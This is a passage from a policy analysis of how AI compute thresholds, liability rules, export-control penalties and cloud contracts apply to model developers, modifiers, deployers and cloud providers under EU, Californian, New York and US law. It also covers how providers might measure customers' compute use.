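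The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would receive one notification, from the original developer, about a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Nobody would have to tell it about the 50 new versions or the compute used to make them. If all 50 companies rented their chips from the same cloud provider, that provider could calculate the total compute, but the Act doesn't require it to.

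This is a reasonable result if the law is meant to find unusually capable models, because 50 small changes to 50 separate copies don't add up to one much more capable model. But the one-third threshold is a poor way to track total compute use, and a modification can matter even if it takes little compute. For example, fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a modifier had significantly changed the model's systemic risk, though it would first have to find out about the change.

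The result also depends on what the modifiers know. If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines give it a fixed threshold instead:

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier doesn't know its training compute |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

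In the example, 10^23 is well below the first figure, so none of the 50 becomes a model provider. Suppose instead that the original model took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP and doesn't pose systemic risk. A company that knows this can use up to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider. A company that doesn't know has a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22, and its 10^23 is about three times that. All 50 could therefore become model providers because the developer didn't disclose how much compute it used for training. Their duties would cover only the modification, such as documenting it and summarising the new training data.

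There is a more serious gap just below 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold for systemic risk. But the modifier has added only 31% of the original compute, so it normally isn't a model provider, and the original developer's own total is still 8 × 10^24. Neither company seems to have to notify the Commission. If the modifier adds 3 × 10^24 instead, or 37.5%, it becomes a model provider. It would then apparently have to count the original model's training compute as well, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

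Many companies fine-tune a model through the developer's API and never receive a copy of it. The guidelines don't specify who the modifier is in that case, though they suggest that control of the parameters may be important. If the developer counts as the modifier, its customers' fine-tuning could be part of the same model's development. The guidelines don't explain whether the developer would then have to add up the computing power used to fine-tune versions for 50 different customers.

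A company can become a model provider without doing any training. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, and another company builds the model into a system and brings that system to the EU, the second company is the model provider. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, that company would have the full set of duties, including giving an account of training it had no part in.

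### Changing what a system is for

Article 25 of the Act transfers duties based on what an AI system, meaning a product built around a model, is used for rather than how much compute it took. The Act treats certain uses as "high-risk", including assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their health insurance. A company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

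An insurer that bought a tool to summarise claims becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it starts using the tool to set premiums for individual health policies, even if it does no further training. Spending 10^23 FLOP to make the same tool better at summaries would not make a company the provider of a high-risk system.

The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. As amended by the European Parliament and Council, Article 25 requires the supplier to hand over enough documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give technical access for testing. These obligations do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will presumably include this restriction in their terms, and a customer that ignores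 it will take on the provider's duties without being entitled to the supplier's documentation.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A cloud provider might count as such a supplier, since "services" is a broad word, but the Act doesn't require it to report its customer's total compute.

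The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

### What is left for deployers?

A deployer that doesn't modify the model or change its purpose has fairly light duties. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. They must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

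Some deployers, including public bodies and companies that price health insurance, must also assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must state how often they intend to use the system, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to report on inference. An insurer that expects to price 20,000 policies a day would have to state that number, but wouldn't have to convert it into FLOP.

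Different authorities would also hold different parts of the relevant information. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and systems whose developer also made the model. It supervises a deployer only if the deployer uses such a system and belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. National authorities supervise the other deployers. The 50 companies in the example could answer to authorities in a dozen countries, none of which would know about the companies the others supervise.

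### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations therefore crosses the threshold if its developer adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations of further training.

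The law covers a company only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computing power itself. If 50 companies fine-tune a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, only the original developer has duties. The law wouldn't cover the model in the EU example, which took 3 × 10^25.

Developers above the threshold must publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions before they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, is above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

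New York's RAISE Act originally had different definitions from California's law, but Governor Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought the two close together. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law imposes a duty on cloud providers or sets a threshold for inference.

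Both laws are vulnerable to federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for federal legislation to replace them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so pre-emption would have to come from Congress or from a court applying existing federal law.

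California nearly imposed duties on cloud providers a year before SB 53. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the bill required the operator to establish who the customer was and why it wanted the compute, and to assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down any models the customer was training or running.

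| Law | Compute that triggers duties | Company that only modifies a model | Operator of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Responsible above about one third of the original compute | No compute duty |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Outside unless it uses that much itself | No duty |
| RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Outside unless it uses that much itself | No duty |
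| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Had to check very large customers |

Unlike the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, SB 1047 would have covered American customers as well as foreign ones. It would have applied to some companies that only ran models, because its customer check depended on how much computing power a customer used. A large model host would have had to identify itself and explain that it wasn't training anything.

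### Should thresholds cover inference?

Suppose the 50 companies in the example now run their fine-tuned models, each with 100 billion active parameters, and each company processes 5 billion tokens a day. Each company then uses 10^21 FLOP a day, and after 100 days it has used more computing power to run its model than to fine-tune it. In a year, the 50 companies together use 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 60% of what it took to train the original model. Running the models doesn't change anyone's position under the three laws that are in force or soon will be.

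One reason to count inference is that training compute is no longer as complete a guide to what a model can do. Developers can often get better results from the same model by letting it compute for longer on each problem. Companies also run models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU Act assumes an AI system has clear limits and fairly stable risks when it reaches the market, and that agents don't fit this assumption well. A training threshold is a particularly clear example of this mismatch, because training compute is the same whether one copy of the model is running or a million.

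A threshold on all computing power would also remove the need to distinguish training from inference, which are already hard to tell apart. The EU guidelines count the compute a model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute it uses to perform the same operations when answering a customer.

But the amount of inference is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. By the same formula, someone who uses 100 million tokens to plan a cyber-attack uses 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 2% of what one of the 50 companies uses in a day, so an inference threshold would mostly capture popular products. Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, arguing that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. The EU's rules on high-risk systems depend on how a system is used, so they would cover the insurer's pricing tool no matter how few policies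 it priced.

Notification is also harder to time for inference than for training. A developer plans a training run in advance, so it can notify the authorities before the run begins. Inference depends on customer demand and has no natural end. With a cumulative threshold of 10^25, one of the 50 companies would take 27 years to cross, but a host serving all 50 would cross in 200 days and stay above it permanently. A threshold on use per quarter, or on capacity, would avoid that problem, but the rule would still have to specify whether the compute belonged to the host or its customers.

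Reed and colleagues, in research funded by Microsoft, would divide responsibility for AI systems according to what each company contributes, knows, controls and can prevent, with the user still primarily responsible. For inference, this would mean asking the host for total FLOP and the deployer for the purpose of the computation. If deployers also had to report FLOP, most would probably copy the host's figure.

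An inference threshold is much easier to justify for requiring reports from large hosts than for capping deployers. A cap would restrict the busiest insurer before it restricted an attacker, while reports would show a regulator where computing power was going and which companies to ask about it.

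## Who pays when a limit is broken?

Suppose a deployer breaks a usage cap and the regulator sets a $10 million penalty. The regulator finds the deployer 80% at fault for running the jobs and the cloud provider 20% at fault for not checking records that would have shown the excess. The provider can afford the whole penalty, but the deployer has only $1 million.

If each company owes only its own share, the provider pays $2 million. The deployer owes $8 million but has only $1 million, so the regulator collects $3 million in total. Under joint and several liability, the regulator can demand the full $10 million from either company. If it collects that from the provider, the provider can recover only $1 million from the deployer and bears the other $9 million, even though the deployer was mostly at fault.

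### The possible rules

Legislators have other options too. Strict liability would make the provider pay even if it did nothing wrong. A knowledge standard would make it pay only if it knew that a breach was happening or highly probable. A safe harbour would protect any provider that had made the required checks. The companies can shift the cost through an indemnity, a contractual promise by one company to cover another's losses.

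The table assumes that the deployer owes the full $10 million whenever the law excuses the provider:

| Rule | Regulator collects | Provider bears | What the rule rewards in a provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability divided by fault | $3m | $2m | Showing that others were more at fault |
| Joint and several liability | $10m | $9m | Avoiding any fault, and choosing customers who can pay |
| Strict liability of the provider | $10m | $9m to $10m | Preventing breaches by any means, including turning customers away |
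| Knowledge standard, if the provider didn't know | $1m | Nothing | Not finding out |
| Safe harbour, if the provider made the checks | $1m | Nothing | Doing whatever is on the list |
| Divided by fault, with an indemnity from the deployer | $2m to $3m | $1m to $2m | Negotiating a better contract |

Existing laws use several of these rules. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that Colorado will divide fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases involving automated decisions. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats AI systems as products, makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is responsible for the same damage. Some US states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. With a threshold of 51%, the provider in the example would pay $2 million. If it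 were 50% at fault, it would pay $5 million, but at 51% it could have to pay $9 million, so companies would spend a lot on legal disputes over that one percentage point.

A court could also divide the unpaid share among the parties who can pay. Suppose a model host operates between the provider and the deployer, and the host and provider are each 10% at fault. The deployer still pays only $1 million of the $8 million it owes. If the court splits the missing $7 million in proportion to fault, the host and provider pay $4.5 million each: their own $1 million plus $3.5 million of the shortfall. A California court did this in 1983, when it raised two solvent parties' shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. Under this method, the provider doesn't have to pay first and then pursue the host.

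Joint and several liability comes from the law of civil wrongs, where it helps ensure that an injured person is compensated. Breaking a compute cap may not injure anyone, and the penalty goes to the government, so collecting $10 million instead of $3 million is useful mainly if it changes how companies behave. Regulators also often fine each offender separately, so there may be no single sum to share.

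### Who can prevent a breach most cheaply?

A common answer in the economics of law is to hold liable whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in 1970, and the economist Steven Shavell analysed it formally in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). Shavell compares liability rules by adding up the harm that still happens, the cost of preventing the rest, and the cost of running the legal system.

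When a customer exceeds a cap on its use of one provider's chips, the provider is probably the most practical party to hold liable, since it already has the records and can cut the customer off. For a cap on tokens, the model host is a better choice. But when a deployer uses several providers, only the deployer knows its total use, and only it can easily decide which jobs to drop.

The choice of who is liable would matter less if companies could negotiate easily and always pay what they owed. A liable deployer could pay its provider to monitor the total computing power used, and a liable provider could charge the deployer for exceeding the limit. These arrangements stop working when one of the companies is too poor to pay.

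*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines parties that can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Suppose a deployer has a 10% chance of breaking the cap by accident, the penalty is $10 million, and better controls that remove the risk cost $300,000. The expected penalty is $1 million, so a company that could pay it in full would buy the controls. A company with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $100,000 and it saves money by taking the risk. Raising the penalty to $50 million wouldn't change its decision.

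Economists have suggested several remedies, including minimum assets, compulsory insurance, and liability for a richer party that has some control over the poorer one. A minimum-asset rule is simple but would exclude many start-ups. Insurance works well if the insurer can see whether the deployer is careful and set the price accordingly. If it can't, the deployer has even less reason to be careful. Making the provider liable avoids both problems if the provider can afford to pay. A reseller with ten employees may be no more able to pay than its customers, in which case the law has to hold a company further up the supply chain liable.

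### Prices, refusals and care

The provider will try to recover its expected losses from its customers. An ordinary deployer might rent 13 H100s at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, or about $285,000 a year, and have a 1% chance each year of causing the $10 million penalty. With the same assets and shares of fault as before, this deployer would cost the provider an average of $20,000 a year if the law divides liability by fault, and $90,000 under joint and several liability. Passing these costs on would raise the deployer's price by 7% or 32%, respectively.

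A deployer with $8 million could pay its own share, so it would cost the provider only $20,000 under either rule. Joint and several liability therefore gives the provider a reason to charge a start-up $70,000 a year more than an established company that is just as careful. The start-up might avoid the surcharge with a deposit, an insurance policy or a guarantee from an investor, but those cost money too.

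Now suppose another customer has a 10% chance of causing the penalty. Under joint and several liability, its expected cost to the provider is $900,000, more than three times the rent it pays, so the provider will turn it away. If liability is divided by fault, the expected cost is $200,000. The provider might then accept the customer if it could run the chips for less than the $85,000 of rent left over, which seems unlikely. The regulator wants the provider to refuse such a customer if the provider has judged the risk correctly. But a provider that can't tell which customers are risky may refuse all new, foreign or hard-to-investigate ones.

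Suppliers sometimes refuse customers well before a court finds wrongdoing. In May 2025 US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list the following month, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Justice Department has since opened a criminal investigation, but the government announced no charges against the company in its November 2026 statement (Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). The timing suggests the request influenced Nvidia, though it may have had other reasons.

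The November 2026 rule on remote access has had quicker effects. Samsung and TSMC, which make chips for other companies, stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, and the Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* attributes both to the new rules. These cases show that legal risk can end large deals within days, but they don't show how companies respond to different ways of sharing a penalty.

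The liability rule also affects how carefully the provider checks its customers. Suppose a yearly review costs $30,000 per deployer and halves the 1% risk. The review reduces the expected penalty by $50,000, so it is worth doing if the penalty reflects the harm. If liability is divided by fault, the review saves the provider only $10,000, so the provider skips it. Under joint and several liability, it saves the provider $45,000, which is more than the review costs.

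The provider may save even more, because joint and several liability applies only to a party with some fault. If the review is enough to show that the provider behaved reasonably, the provider avoids the entire $9 million. That is a stronger incentive than strict liability gives, and possibly too strong, since a provider might pay for a lot of paperwork just to avoid being found even 1% at fault.

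None of this makes the poor deployer more careful, because it loses its $1 million under either rule. Any improvement has to come from the provider, which can monitor the deployer, limit its chips or write stricter terms into its contract.

### Ignorance and checklists

A knowledge standard is fairer to a provider with thousands of customers and puts less pressure on it to refuse them. But it rewards a provider for not looking into what its customers do. US export law tries to prevent this by requiring sellers to follow up warning signs, as Avellar and Grunewald explain. On Katten's reading, the November 2026 rule also presumes knowledge when a data centre refuses to answer.

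Both measures rely on something prompting the seller to ask. A provider that never adds up a customer's use across accounts may not see any warning sign. The regulator could solve this by requiring providers to calculate that total. The knowledge standard would then be much like a safe harbour, because a provider that calculated the total and found nothing wrong would be protected.

Safe harbours are predictable, which probably matters most to small providers that can't afford a large legal department. But their value depends on which checks are on the list. If the list doesn't mention usage, a provider that has verified a customer's owners has little reason to act when the customer's use suddenly increases fortyfold. A sensible law would withdraw the protection as soon as the provider learned of a probable breach. The government would also need to keep the list up to date and explain it.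 CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that US government training and outreach on export controls has slowed while penalties have risen, which is the wrong combination for this approach.

### A test with mock jurors

An old worry about joint and several liability is that juries will misuse it. If jurors know that an injured person can collect all the damages from a rich company that is 1% at fault, they may assign it that 1% even when it did nothing wrong.

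Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 people in the United States, recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four stories in which a generative AI system contributed to accidental harm, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data, for a total of 398 sets of judgments. Participants first assigned a percentage of the fault to each of the victim, the AI's deployer, its user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

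Before a third round, the experimenters randomly assigned about a third of the participants to learn only about rules that divide liability by fault. Each of the others learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, which was either joint and several liability, a version of it that begins at 51% of the fault, or one of two rules that deny compensation to a victim who is partly to blame. A calculator converted everyone's percentages into amounts of money.

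Learning about joint and several liability hardly changed the verdicts. It raised the share of judgments that found the deployer at least 1% at fault by 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5). Of the 58 judgments that assigned the deployer no fault before participants learned the rule, only two changed afterwards. For the 51% version, the estimated effect was 6.8 points (−1.3 to 14.9), so a fairly large effect remains possible. With all four rules combined, the share of verdicts that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 points (0.3 to 7.6).

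The experiment also found that 69 of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories (36%) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They made 97 such judgments. When they had to reassign the AI's share, they gave at least part of it to the victim or the user, instead of the deployer, in 71 of the 97 (73%). Some of this may reflect participants raising everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for that, the victim or user received extra blame in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

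Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators should make deployers and users jointly and severally liable when both fail to take reasonable care and together cause a single harm. The victim could then collect from the deployer even if the jury put most of the blame on a user with no money. This rule wouldn't help if the jury shifted the blame to the victim. They note that Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for toxic pollution.

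The findings are somewhat reassuring about juries, though the participants judged short written stories without discussing them with anyone. They apply less well to compute limits, because none of the stories included a cloud provider and the experimenters didn't tell participants which parties could afford to pay. A regulator usually knows who can afford to pay, and it may be under pressure to collect.

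### When only the total is known

All these rules assume that the regulator can identify who broke the limit. With a single cap on a provider or reseller, it may see only that the customers' combined use was too high. Environmental regulators have the same problem with farms along a river. They can measure the fertiliser in the water but often can't trace it to a particular field.

In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988), the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed charging every polluter according to the total. Each one pays

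t × (total − limit)

where t is the harm done by one extra unit. Suppose 50 deployers together exceed a limit by 100 units, and each unit does $1,000 of harm. Every deployer pays $1,000 × 100, or $100,000. The regulator collects $5 million for $100,000 of harm.

Charging every deployer for the full $100,000 of harm gives each one the right incentive, even though the regulator can't see what any of them did. If a deployer cuts its use by one unit, the total falls by one unit and the deployer saves $1,000, which is exactly the harm it has prevented. If the regulator instead divided the $100,000 equally, each deployer would pay $2,000 and would save only $20 by cutting one unit, so most would leave the effort to others. If the full charge works as intended, the total stays at the limit and nobody pays anything.

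In Segerson's full scheme, the same formula also pays polluters when the total is below the limit. With 50 deployers and a total 100 units below the limit, the government would owe them $5 million. Legislators could drop these payments, and probably would.

Economists have tested such schemes in laboratories, usually with students who play companies and earn real money. In John Spraggon's (2002) experiments with groups of six, payments that rose and fell with the group's total brought groups close to the target on average, while a fixed fine for missing the target was much less reliable. Individual players often chose levels far from the predicted ones, so a group could hit its target inefficiently. However, in a game where the polluters also harmed one another, Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005) found that the group fine worked well, and that combining charges and subsidies left the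 players worse off than no regulation. When Poe and colleagues (2004) let players talk to each other, players under a scheme with subsidies agreed to cut pollution well below the target and collect the money.

These experiments involved a few people who could see the group's results after every round. Fifty deployers on one cloud don't know each other's plans and may not know who the others are. A careful deployer could be billed $100,000 because a stranger's product became popular. Some would be unable to pay, which weakens their incentive in the way Shavell described, and others would leave for a provider whose customers use less computing power.

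The comparison with a river is also imperfect, because a provider or host can usually meter every account. Charging everyone for the total therefore makes more sense as a fallback. For example, the regulator could let any deployer opt out of the scheme if it agreed to have its use measured separately and pay only for its own excess. Careful deployers would probably accept, and the shared charge would then fall on those who preferred not to be measured.

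### What US export fines look like

No government has yet fined a company for breaking a cap on compute use, so the nearest evidence comes from US export controls. The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million per violation and 20 years in prison. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars other businesses from dealing with it in any transaction covered by the rules. Such a denial could be worse than the fine for a data-centre operator that needs new chips every few years.

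The transaction's value is easy to establish for a sale. At $30,000 each, 800 H100s cost $24 million, so the maximum penalty is twice that, $48 million. A rental is less clear. If BIS counted the rent, a one-month lease of the same chips at $2.50 an hour each would be worth $1.4 million, and the maximum would be about $2.9 million. If it counted the value of the chips, the maximum would still be $48 million. The total under the per-violation limit would also depend on whether BIS treated a lease as one violation or several.

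Actual penalties vary widely. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed to pay $252 million, the most the law allows, for illegally exporting $126 million of equipment to China. The company had shipped machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to a customer it needed a licence to supply. The settlement also requires it to audit its compliance programme several times. The employees responsible no longer work there (BIS (2026)).

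The German company Bosch paid a $36 million penalty for selling $72 million of controlled goods and software to Huawei, a banned Chinese company, between 2020 and 2024 (Morales (2026), *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). The penalty was half the value of the sales instead of twice the value. Bosch cooperated with the government and became the first company to avoid prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Companies that promptly report their own violations can also earn a lower penalty (Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026)). Such leniency matters for limits on computing power because the provider or deployer often has the only good records, and a regulator that punished everyone equally would see fewer of those records.

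Whether such fines deter companies depends on how often BIS catches offenders. If a company makes a 50% profit on an illegal sale, a fine of twice the sale's value removes the expected gain only when the chance of being caught is at least one in four. At Bosch's rate, the fine would only cancel the profit even if BIS caught every offender. This calculation leaves out prison, forfeitures and lost export privileges, which may matter more to managers than the fine.

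David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the fines were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*). His superior, Jeffrey Kessler, said in July that too many companies had seen export controls as a cost of doing business, though he believed this had changed (Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*). Total civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 (Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*), though a few large cases can account for much of such an increase.

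Bills in both houses of Congress would raise the maximum penalty to $1.2 million per violation or four times the transaction's value. Keith Self introduced the House bill in November 2025 (Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025)), and the Senate version went to committee in June 2026 (BillTrack50's *US S4883* (2026)). With a maximum of four times the value, a one-in-eight chance of being caught would be enough in the example above. A higher maximum wouldn't affect a company that can't pay the current one.

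### Who is liable after a resale?

Nvidia and the companies that build servers with its chips aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor resells the hardware, unless they know the distributor intends to divert it. The distributor is responsible for its own conduct, even if it is foreign. US officials summarise this as "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company by itself, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict someone and, if they are abroad, to have them extradited. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracing chips through a foreign company may be impractical without its government's help.

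Selling through a distributor doesn't protect a company that knows who the final customer is. Lambda Research, a small American maker of optical-design software, supplied Huawei's Japanese subsidiary partly through a distributor whose documents named the customer. In October 2026 it settled 66 alleged violations for $2 million, which it won't have to pay if it complies with the settlement for a year. BIS charged 11 of the 66 as knowing violations. Managers had read news reports about the restrictions on Huawei and looked at what competitors were doing, but they didn't seek legal advice until April 2025 (Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026)).

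Most of the other violations were automatic software updates, each of which BIS counted separately. Seven of the updates went to a Chinese customer that had been unrestricted when it bought its licences. This is probably relevant to cloud providers, because their service also continues long after the contract is signed. If BIS treated every new allocation of chips to a restricted customer as a separate violation, an automated system could produce thousands in a day.

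A California manufacturer also received a suspended penalty in April 2026, of $1.7 million for 18 violations involving about $400,000 of brushes that it had sold to two restricted Chinese companies through distributors (KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026)). Suspension lets BIS punish small companies without bankrupting them. It also partly addresses the problem of companies that can't pay, since they can still lose their export privileges.

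Criminal prosecutors have so far focused on alleged smuggling. According to Business Today, the government says it has charged 17 defendants in six investigations involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 case in which prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, for allegedly conspiring to send chips to China and deceive inspectors. Prosecuting individuals can deter managers whose company would otherwise pay the fine.

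The principle that "the law follows the goods" works less well for rented compute, because the customer never receives any goods. General bans on causing or assisting a violation might still apply to the customer. But a customer can simply close its account, while an operator that wants more American chips can't easily ignore BIS.

Under the separate rule for H200 sales to China, a seller can also be punished for what it certifies, even if its lack of knowledge would otherwise protect it. An applicant has to verify, for example, that a buyer that rents out computing power won't pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to undisclosed recipients without permission. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters about the risk of making such certifications.

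### What cloud contracts add

Cloud providers already try to pass these risks to their customers. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement requires the customer to indemnify Amazon for losses from third-party claims about the customer's use, including violations of law by the customer or its users. A model host that rents from Amazon would therefore be answerable to Amazon for what its deployers did, and would need similar promises from them. Google's cloud terms contain an indemnity for legal proceedings that arise from misuse of its services.

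Such indemnity clauses may not cover a regulator's fine. The companies wrote them mainly for lawsuits, and a penalty that a provider agrees to in a settlement may not count as a third-party claim or proceeding. Courts in some countries also refuse to enforce an indemnity for a fine, especially if the company seeking the money broke the law deliberately. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, which are usually confidential.

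Even a fully enforceable indemnity is worth only as much as the deployer can pay. In the $10 million example, the provider would recover at most $1 million. The indemnity could also reduce the amount the regulator collects. If the law divided the penalty by fault and the provider collected on the indemnity first, the deployer would have nothing left to pay the regulator, which would receive only the provider's $2 million.

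A rich customer creates the opposite problem. A deployer that can cover the whole penalty may agree to indemnify the provider in return for a lower price, and the provider then loses its financial reason to check for breaches. This is acceptable if the deployer can prevent a breach most cheaply. But if the law made the provider liable because it has better records, the indemnity defeats the law's purpose. Legislators could prevent this by banning indemnities for the part of a penalty that reflects the provider's own fault.

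Suspension clauses may matter more than indemnities because they let the provider act before the penalty grows. Amazon's agreement allows it to suspend an account as soon as it gives notice if the customer's use could expose Amazon to liability. The customer still owes fees while suspended, and the agreement limits what the customer can recover from Amazon. Google's terms normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of Google's usage policy.

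A provider facing $9 million of liability has good reason to use such a clause early, perhaps on weak evidence, because suspending an innocent customer costs it little more than lost rent. If that customer is a model host, its deployers can't complain under a contract with the provider because they don't have one. A law that makes providers pay for customers' breaches could reduce this danger by requiring providers to limit the offending account first where they can, and to compensate customers they suspend without reasonable grounds.

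## What can be measured without reading customers' data?

A cloud provider that suspends a customer for breaking a compute limit needs evidence, which it usually has to gather without opening the customer's files. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google limit their own access to customers' data, by contract and by offering encryption they can't undo. Providers can still count chips and hours, and measure how much data and electricity the machines use.

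### From a bill to a total

Suppose a customer rents 500 H100s for 30 days. From the bill alone, the provider can calculate that the chips could perform at most about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, running at peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The allocation logs record when the provider assigned chips to jobs. If they show that the customer ran jobs for only three-quarters of the month, the maximum falls to 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP. To estimate how much computation the chips actually performed, the provider also needs their utilisation. At 40% the total is 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but it could range from 1.9 × 10^23 at 20% to 5.8 × 10^23 at 60%.

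That range is much wider than the 30% error the European Commission allows in estimates of training compute, and it isn't an extreme case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the utilisation of AI chips anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Training commonly reaches about 50%.

Other records help narrow the range. Counters on the chips directly measure how busy they are. Power draw separates busy machines from idle ones. Network traffic shows which machines are exchanging data, which suggests whether the 500 chips are working on one large job or many small ones.

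Ansari considers it possible today to monitor computing use through billing records and similar data, though this covers only the provider's own machines. A tamper-resistant meter on the chip would be far better, but it doesn't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that getting it into enough chips would take another four years.

### The provisioning audit

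Under Avellar and Grunewald's compute provisioning audit, the provider itself would apply this calculation to each customer and report the totals to the US government twice a year. Checking the totals against billed hours would catch arithmetic mistakes, but an auditor would also have to count the chips to detect a customer left out of both sets of records.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit as novel, meaning that nobody uses it yet for export controls or in other verification systems, but they think BIS could introduce it within about a year. They rate its effectiveness as medium because it offers meaningful assurance but a sophisticated company could get around it. They also call it "relatively invasive", a label for methods that need limited or remote access to a company's systems but no continuing access to confidential operating data. That may slightly understate how invasive the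 audit is, since a list of how much each customer computes is commercially sensitive. All three ratings are based on their judgement rather than tests. They suggest limiting the audit to customers above a set number of chip-hours in places where prohibited uses are more likely.

A separate check would compare what customers say they do with public records of their business. Unusually high compute use by a biology laboratory, for example, might prompt questions. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a front company can choose a line of business that explains its computing. They also note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need unusually large amounts of compute.

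### Training or inference?

A FLOP total is enough to apply a limit on all computing, but a training threshold also requires someone to work out which computing was training. Training and inference produce different patterns of network traffic and power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips process a batch of data together, exchange results, update the model and repeat. The chips send a lot of data to each other but exchange little with the outside world, and their power use rises and falls about once a second. Inference responds to users' requests as they arrive, so it is less regular and involves more internet traffic.

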